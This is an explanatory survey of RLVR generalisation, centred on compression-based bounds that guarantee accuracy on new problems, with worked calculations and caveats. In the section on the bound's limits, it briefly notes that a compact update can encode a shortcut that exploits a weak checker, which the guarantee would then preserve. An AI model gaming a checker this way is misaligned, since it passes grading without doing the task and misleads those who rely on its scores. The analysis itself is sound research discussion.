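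Supervised training can transfer well when its examples are varied. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built 5,465 simulated office tasks across 223 applications and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on successful solutions. The model's score on MCP-Mark, a separate test of using software tools, rose from 42.5% to 68.5%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B also raised its MCP-Mark score, but lowered its score on conversations that require several rounds of tool use from 63.3% to 54.1%.

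### Gains in subjects outside the training data

A changed rule still leaves most of a task the same, whereas *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gains from RLVR carry over to other subjects. The study compared published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, and also trained models on one subject at a time. In both cases, gains were substantial on tasks similar to the training data but inconsistent elsewhere, and they could vanish in subjects that require a different kind of reasoning.

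This doesn't contradict the gains from the 400 generators, because the six benchmarks in that experiment all involved mathematics, programming or logic. *Where and What to Reward?* found a similar limit. After the first few passes through the data, models trained on different mixtures had similar scores in mathematics and programming. Scores on open-ended requests depended on how many such requests the training data contained, and models trained only with a checker remained well behind the others.

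Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *AGENTMERCURY*, report gains on tasks much less similar to the training tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning on 43,300 tasks in simulated businesses that required using several software services together. Its score rose from 45.9% to 56.0% on AIME 2026 and from 36.6% to 44.0% on a programming benchmark, although the training tasks were not designed for either. On a separate test of office work, its average rose from 12.3% to 15.7%, but its score in one of the eight areas fell from 9.2% to 5.6%.

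Business tasks are unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so the model may mainly have learned to finish its answers within the length limit. The share of responses that hit the limit fell substantially during training. A larger model from the same family, which already scored 91.0% on AIME, improved only to 91.9%. Jeong and Yoon did not compare different numbers of businesses or test rewarding the model only for finishing, so the result doesn't show how much task variety contributed.

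Thousands of varied tasks don't guarantee a large gain even on similar work. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on their office tasks with reinforcement learning, and its score on a test of 600 office tasks rose from 37.6% to 40.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Its training reward kept rising after its test score levelled off.

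## A guaranteed lower limit on accuracy for new problems

A high training reward reliably predicts accuracy on new problems only if there is a limit on the generalisation gap. Zhu and colleagues prove such a limit in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. For a four-billion-parameter model trained in four subjects, they guarantee with 95% confidence that accuracy is at most 6 to 11 points lower on new problems than on the training problems.

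Such a guarantee is called a generalisation bound. Many bounds for large models are vacuous, meaning true but useless, such as a guarantee that accuracy will be at least −30%. Informative bounds already existed for some reinforcement learning on control tasks. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), for example, derives them for Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method for these tasks. Zhu and colleagues' bounds are the first for billion-parameter language models trained with RLVR.

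### Short updates cannot hold many answers

The update is the change that training makes to a model's parameters. The starting model and the update together determine the trained model, so everything the model learned in training must be in the update. An update that can be described in a few thousand bits cannot contain hundreds of thousands of answers.

Suppose an answer key holds 456,285 yes-or-no answers, each decided by a coin toss, so that there is nothing to learn except the answers themselves. There are 2^456,285 possible keys, but at most 2^5,000 different model updates fit in 5,000 bits. If each update determines one set of answers, the chance that any of them matches a random key exactly is at most one in 2^451,285. So if a model with a 5,000-bit update does well on a real answer key, it has almost certainly learned something the problems have in common, and new problems from the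 same source will have it too.

The argument fails with only 1,209 coin tosses. There are far more 5,000-bit updates than possible answer keys, so one of the updates could store all the answers.

The idea is older than RLVR. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) begins with neural networks' ability to fit randomly labelled data, which shows that they can memorise. Networks trained on structured data turned out to be much more compressible than previously known, and the paper argues that this compressibility alone explains much of their success on new data.

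### The theorem

Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible update h satisfies

R(h) ≥ R̂(h) − Δ × (1 + 1/√n) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- R(h) is the population reward of the updated model.
- R̂(h) is the average reward measured on the training prompts.
- m is the number of training prompts, drawn independently from the same distribution as the new ones.
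- n is the number of outputs sampled for each prompt.
- Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, which is 1 when rewards are 0 or 1.
- C is the number of bits needed to describe the update h.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, 0.05 for 95% confidence.

The proof begins with Hoeffding's inequality. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an update is fixed before seeing the data, the chance that its average reward over m prompts exceeds its true average by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). Training breaks this condition because it chooses an update that does well on those prompts. The proof therefore needs a bound that holds simultaneously for every update training could have chosen.

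Zhu and colleagues achieve this by dividing the permitted failure probability among all possible updates. Each extra bit in an update's description halves its share, so an update of C bits gets roughly (δ/2) × 2^(−C). Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the square root in the theorem, except for the term 2 ln C, which accounts for marking where the description ends. This division is a prior, like the preference for simple programs in the examples about finding rules. Bounds that start from a prior are called PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

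The factor 1 + 1/√n combines two sources of error. The 1 covers the error from having only m prompts, which Zhu and colleagues call extrinsic. The 1/√n covers the intrinsic error, which comes from judging the model by n sampled outputs per prompt instead of by its exact success rate. Only more prompts or a shorter update can reduce the extrinsic error.

### Random outputs from fixed noise

The proof needs one fixed set of data on which to compare every possible update. Supervised learning has such a dataset, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates the outputs, so changing the policy also changes the distribution of texts that the checker grades. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) identified this as a main obstacle to proving such bounds and addressed it by drawing all the randomness in advance.

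For a language model, this means drawing a random number for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the output. The software adds each number to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this method picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.5. The totals are −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 for "yes" and −1.20 + 1.5 = 0.30 for "no", so the model writes "no". If an update raises "yes" to 0.9 and lowers "no" to 0.1, the same random numbers give totals of 0.09 and −0.80, and the model writes "yes".

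Once the noise is fixed, a prompt and an update determine the whole output and therefore the reward. Each prompt with its noise then works like an ordinary training example, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. Treating the noise as part of the example doesn't change the distribution of the model's outputs. This approach also covers conversations of several turns if the other side, such as a database, always gives the same response to the same request.

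### The penalty for a 5,000-bit update

Take an update of 5,000 bits, 64 outputs per prompt, rewards of 0 or 1, and 95% confidence. The three terms in the numerator are

- 5,000 × ln 2 = 3,465.7
- 2 × ln 5,000 = 17.0
- ln(2/0.05) = 3.7

and they add up to 3,486.5. The length of the update accounts for over 99% of this. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence would add only 3.9.

With 456,285 prompts, the square root is √(3,486.5 / 912,570) = 0.062. Multiplying by 1 + 1/8 gives 0.070, or 7.0 percentage points, of which 6.2 come from the limited number of prompts and 0.8 from sampling outputs.

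With 1,209 prompts, the same calculation gives √(3,486.5 / 2,418) × 1.125 = 1.35, or 135 percentage points. Even for a model that scored 100% in training, the guaranteed lower limit on accuracy would then be −35%.

The table also shows the penalty for a 208-bit update, the size of the 13 trained numbers in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*.

| Training prompts | Penalty, 5,000 bits | Penalty, 208 bits |
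|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,697 points | 1,002 points |
| 1,209 | 135 points | 29 points |
| 10,000 | 47 points | 10 points |
| 100,000 | 15 points | 3.2 points |
| 456,285 | 7.0 points | 1.5 points |

Sampling 64 outputs for each of the 456,285 training prompts would take about 29 million rollouts, so Zhu and colleagues measured the training reward on 4,096 prompts drawn at random. Estimating the reward from this sample lowers the guaranteed accuracy by a further √(ln(3/δ) / (2 × 4,096)) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. A model that scored 70% on the sample would then have a guaranteed accuracy of about 61% on new problems.

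### Making the update small enough

With 500,000 prompts, a penalty of 10 points allows an update of about 11,400 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes. Ordinary training changes billions of parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way to train fewer. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In their blog post *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Zhu, Alur and Kang estimate that for a four-billion-parameter model, even the smallest standard adapter is more than 500 times too large.

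The theorem charges only for the final update, whatever process produced it. Zhu and colleagues therefore let a large adapter do the exploring and afterwards compressed what it had learned, in three stages:

1. **Training a teacher.** They trained a large LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary RLVR for 200 steps, using 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt.
2. **Distillation.** A student with far fewer trainable numbers wrote its own outputs and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. It used TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues developed for training as few as one number. The student had 16 trainable numbers in each of 249 parts of the model, or 3,984 in all.
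3. **Quantisation.** They rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values.

Storing one of five equally common values takes about 2.3 bits, so an update of 3,984 numbers would need about 9,250 bits. The actual updates were shorter because some values were more common than others. In programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the numbers had the same value, close to zero. A code that uses fewer bits for common values reduced these two updates to under 4,000 bits. The totals include 80 bits to list the five values and 4 bits to record how many values the researchers chose to allow. On average, the compressed students took up about 1/14,800 as much space as their teachers.

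Distillation helps because a teacher can correct every token, while a checker gives one mark to the whole output. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small student directly with RLVR instead, its guaranteed accuracy was 15 points lower on average. They also tried a two-billion-parameter model with the smallest standard LoRA adapter, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy of the untrained model.

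### The guarantees in four subjects

The largest of the four datasets contained text-to-SQL tasks, in which the model turns a question into a query in SQL, the language of databases. Putting the published sizes into the formula gives these penalties:

| Subject | Training prompts | Size of update | Penalty for prompts and outputs | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 8.6 points | 10.9 points |
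| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 5.5 points | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 6.1 points | 8.3 points |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 3.7 points | 6.0 points |

These totals match the reported gaps of 6 to 11 points between the students' measured and guaranteed accuracy. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Their guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the untrained model's measured accuracy.

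A low starting score makes it easier to show improvement over the untrained model. The text-to-SQL checker accepts only queries inside a marked solution block, and the training reward subtracts a point for answers the checker cannot parse. On that scale, the untrained model averaged 0.04 and the student averaged 0.64. Some of the guaranteed gain may therefore come from learning to submit queries in the required format, as with the boxed answers in mathematics.

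Zhu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that training gave the model new capabilities that generalise. The bound supports the claim that the improvement generalises, but it does not show whether training created a new capability or elicited an existing one. An update of less than a kilobyte is easier to explain as elicitation, since it can hold little new knowledge.

### How strong the evidence against memorisation is

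The maths update has 7,726 bits for 456,285 problems, or about one bit for every 59 problems. If each answer were a whole number from 0 to 999, storing it would take about 10 bits, so the whole update could hold about 775 answers, or 0.2% of the dataset. A table of answers stored in the update therefore cannot explain the model's higher accuracy on the rest of the problems.

The experiment gave the model little opportunity to memorise. Training had two stages of 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step, so it used at most 25,600 different prompts, less than 6% of the dataset in any of the four subjects. Most of the 4,096 prompts in the accuracy estimate were therefore new to the model. If the dataset had contained only those 25,600 prompts, the penalty for the maths update would have been 36 points instead of 8.6. The experiment does not test what happens when a model sees the same few problems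 many times.

It also means that an ordinary test would have given a tighter guarantee. Zhu and colleagues prove a second theorem for prompts that played no part in producing the model. The length of the update then drops out, and the penalty becomes

(1 + 1/√n) × √( ln(2/δ) / (2m′) ),

where m′ is the number of separate prompts. With 500 prompts and 64 outputs each, this is 6.8 points, slightly better than a 5,000-bit update achieves with 456,285 training prompts. With 4,096 prompts it is 2.4 points. Someone who only wants to know how well a model will do should therefore set aside a few hundred problems. The compression bound is more useful when there are no problems to spare, or as an explanation of why good training scores carried over.

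Morris and colleagues used more extreme compression and a smaller dataset. They trained 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits), for three passes over all 7,473 GSM8K training problems. With these values, the formula gives a penalty of about 12 points. If the training reward was close to the model's test score of 91%, the guaranteed accuracy would be about 79%, just above the 76% the model scored before training.

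In their experiments, training even a single number raised the score by about four points. With a different evaluation setup, the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers on harder problems raised this to 91.8%. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from correcting how the model responded to one prompt format. Morris and colleagues similarly theorize that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

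Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match the performance of reinforcement learning. With fewer than 100 trainable parameters, the fine-tuned model did barely better than the starting model, even on the training problems. This fits Morris and colleagues' hypothesis about information content.

### Answers that the starting model already holds

A short update cannot store many answers, but if the pre-training data was contaminated, a few bits could be enough to make the model reproduce answers it had already stored. The description length counts only the update, not the four billion parameters of the starting model.

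The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the prior doesn't depend on the training prompts. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that researchers may use data to choose a prior, but they must either keep it separate from the data used to calculate the bound or account for its influence. Here the prior favours models that differ from Qwen3.5-4B by a short update, so Qwen's training data matters. Zhu and colleagues took their maths problems from NuminaMath, which appeared in 2024, before Qwen3.5 was released in February 2026. If Qwen trained on those problems, its score on them could exceed its score on new ones by more than the penalty allows. The same caution applies to Morris and colleagues' result on GSM8K, which is older than NuminaMath.

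### Problems that are not independent

The formula treats every prompt as a separate draw, but collections of maths problems contain many copies. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) combined several public datasets and removed each question whose full text appeared inside another, which eliminated 27.2% of the maths problems and 7.5% of the programming problems. *Big-Math* (2025) found that nearly all the problems in MATH and GSM8K had duplicates elsewhere in its collection. If 27.2% of Zhu and colleagues' maths problems were copies, counting only the rest would raise the penalty for prompts and outputs from 8.6 to 10.1 points.

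The structure of the text-to-SQL dataset matters much more. Its 2.5 million questions concern only 16,583 databases, an average of 153 questions each. The guarantee is reasonable for new questions about the same databases. But a company with its own database would want to know the accuracy on new databases, where the number of independent examples is closer to 16,583. With m = 16,583, the penalty would be 46 points instead of 3.7.

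### Other limits of the guarantee

A guaranteed accuracy of 60% means only that at least 60% of new outputs would earn the reward, whether or not they are right. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that incorrect questions and answers add considerable noise to NuminaMath, because much of the data was extracted by software that reads scanned pages. Wrong programs that pass weak tests also earn the reward. Since a short update can easily encode a shortcut that works on every problem, the bound can guarantee that a model will keep exploiting the checker on new problems.

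The guarantee also applies only to new problems from the same distribution. To guarantee accuracy in another subject, researchers must apply the second theorem to labelled problems from that subject. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the guaranteed accuracy in a different subject exceeded the untrained model's accuracy in nine of twelve cases. The theorem does not cover live tools whose behaviour changes over time.

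No one has yet shown that the method works for much larger models. The formula does not depend on the size of the starting model, and Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of full performance. This suggests that short updates may be easier to find for larger models. But their experiments covered only mathematics, and Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models.

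### What an uninformative bound means

If the update is short and the dataset is large, the bound guarantees that the model will do nearly as well on new problems as on its training problems. If the penalty exceeds 100 points, the model could have memorised its training problems, but it didn't necessarily do so.

With one training problem, no update is short enough for the bound to guarantee accuracy above zero. Even a one-bit update has a penalty of 167 points, so the bound could not have predicted the large gains from training on the sail problem. Those gains came mostly from habits that the untrained model already had, which the formula has no term for.

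In another example, the large teacher adapters generalised better than their students, although only the students had a useful guarantee. Applying the bound directly to standard adapters on Qwen3.5-4B gave nothing informative, because the adapters' descriptions were too long. But the teachers were more accurate than the students on the 4,096 sampled prompts, most of which the teachers had never trained on.

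The penalty also depends on how researchers encode the update. With a simple code that uses three bits for every number, the programming update takes 12,036 bits instead of 3,426. This raises the penalty for prompts and outputs from 5.5 to 10.2 points, although the model and its answers are the same.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, make a broader criticism of generalisation measures calculated from trained networks. In their experiments on image classifiers, small changes to the training settings hardly affected test error but could reverse the trend of some measures. They also question whether a tight compression bound explains generalisation, and report that the tightest existing one fails in both of its components. For RLVR, this means a guarantee for a compressed student does not explain why its uncompressed teacher generalises.

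A different prior could also make a bound informative without any new data. Zhu and colleagues' prior favours short descriptions because short descriptions work for any task. A prior that gave more probability to the kinds of update RLVR usually produces would lower the penalty, if researchers chose it without using the training problems.
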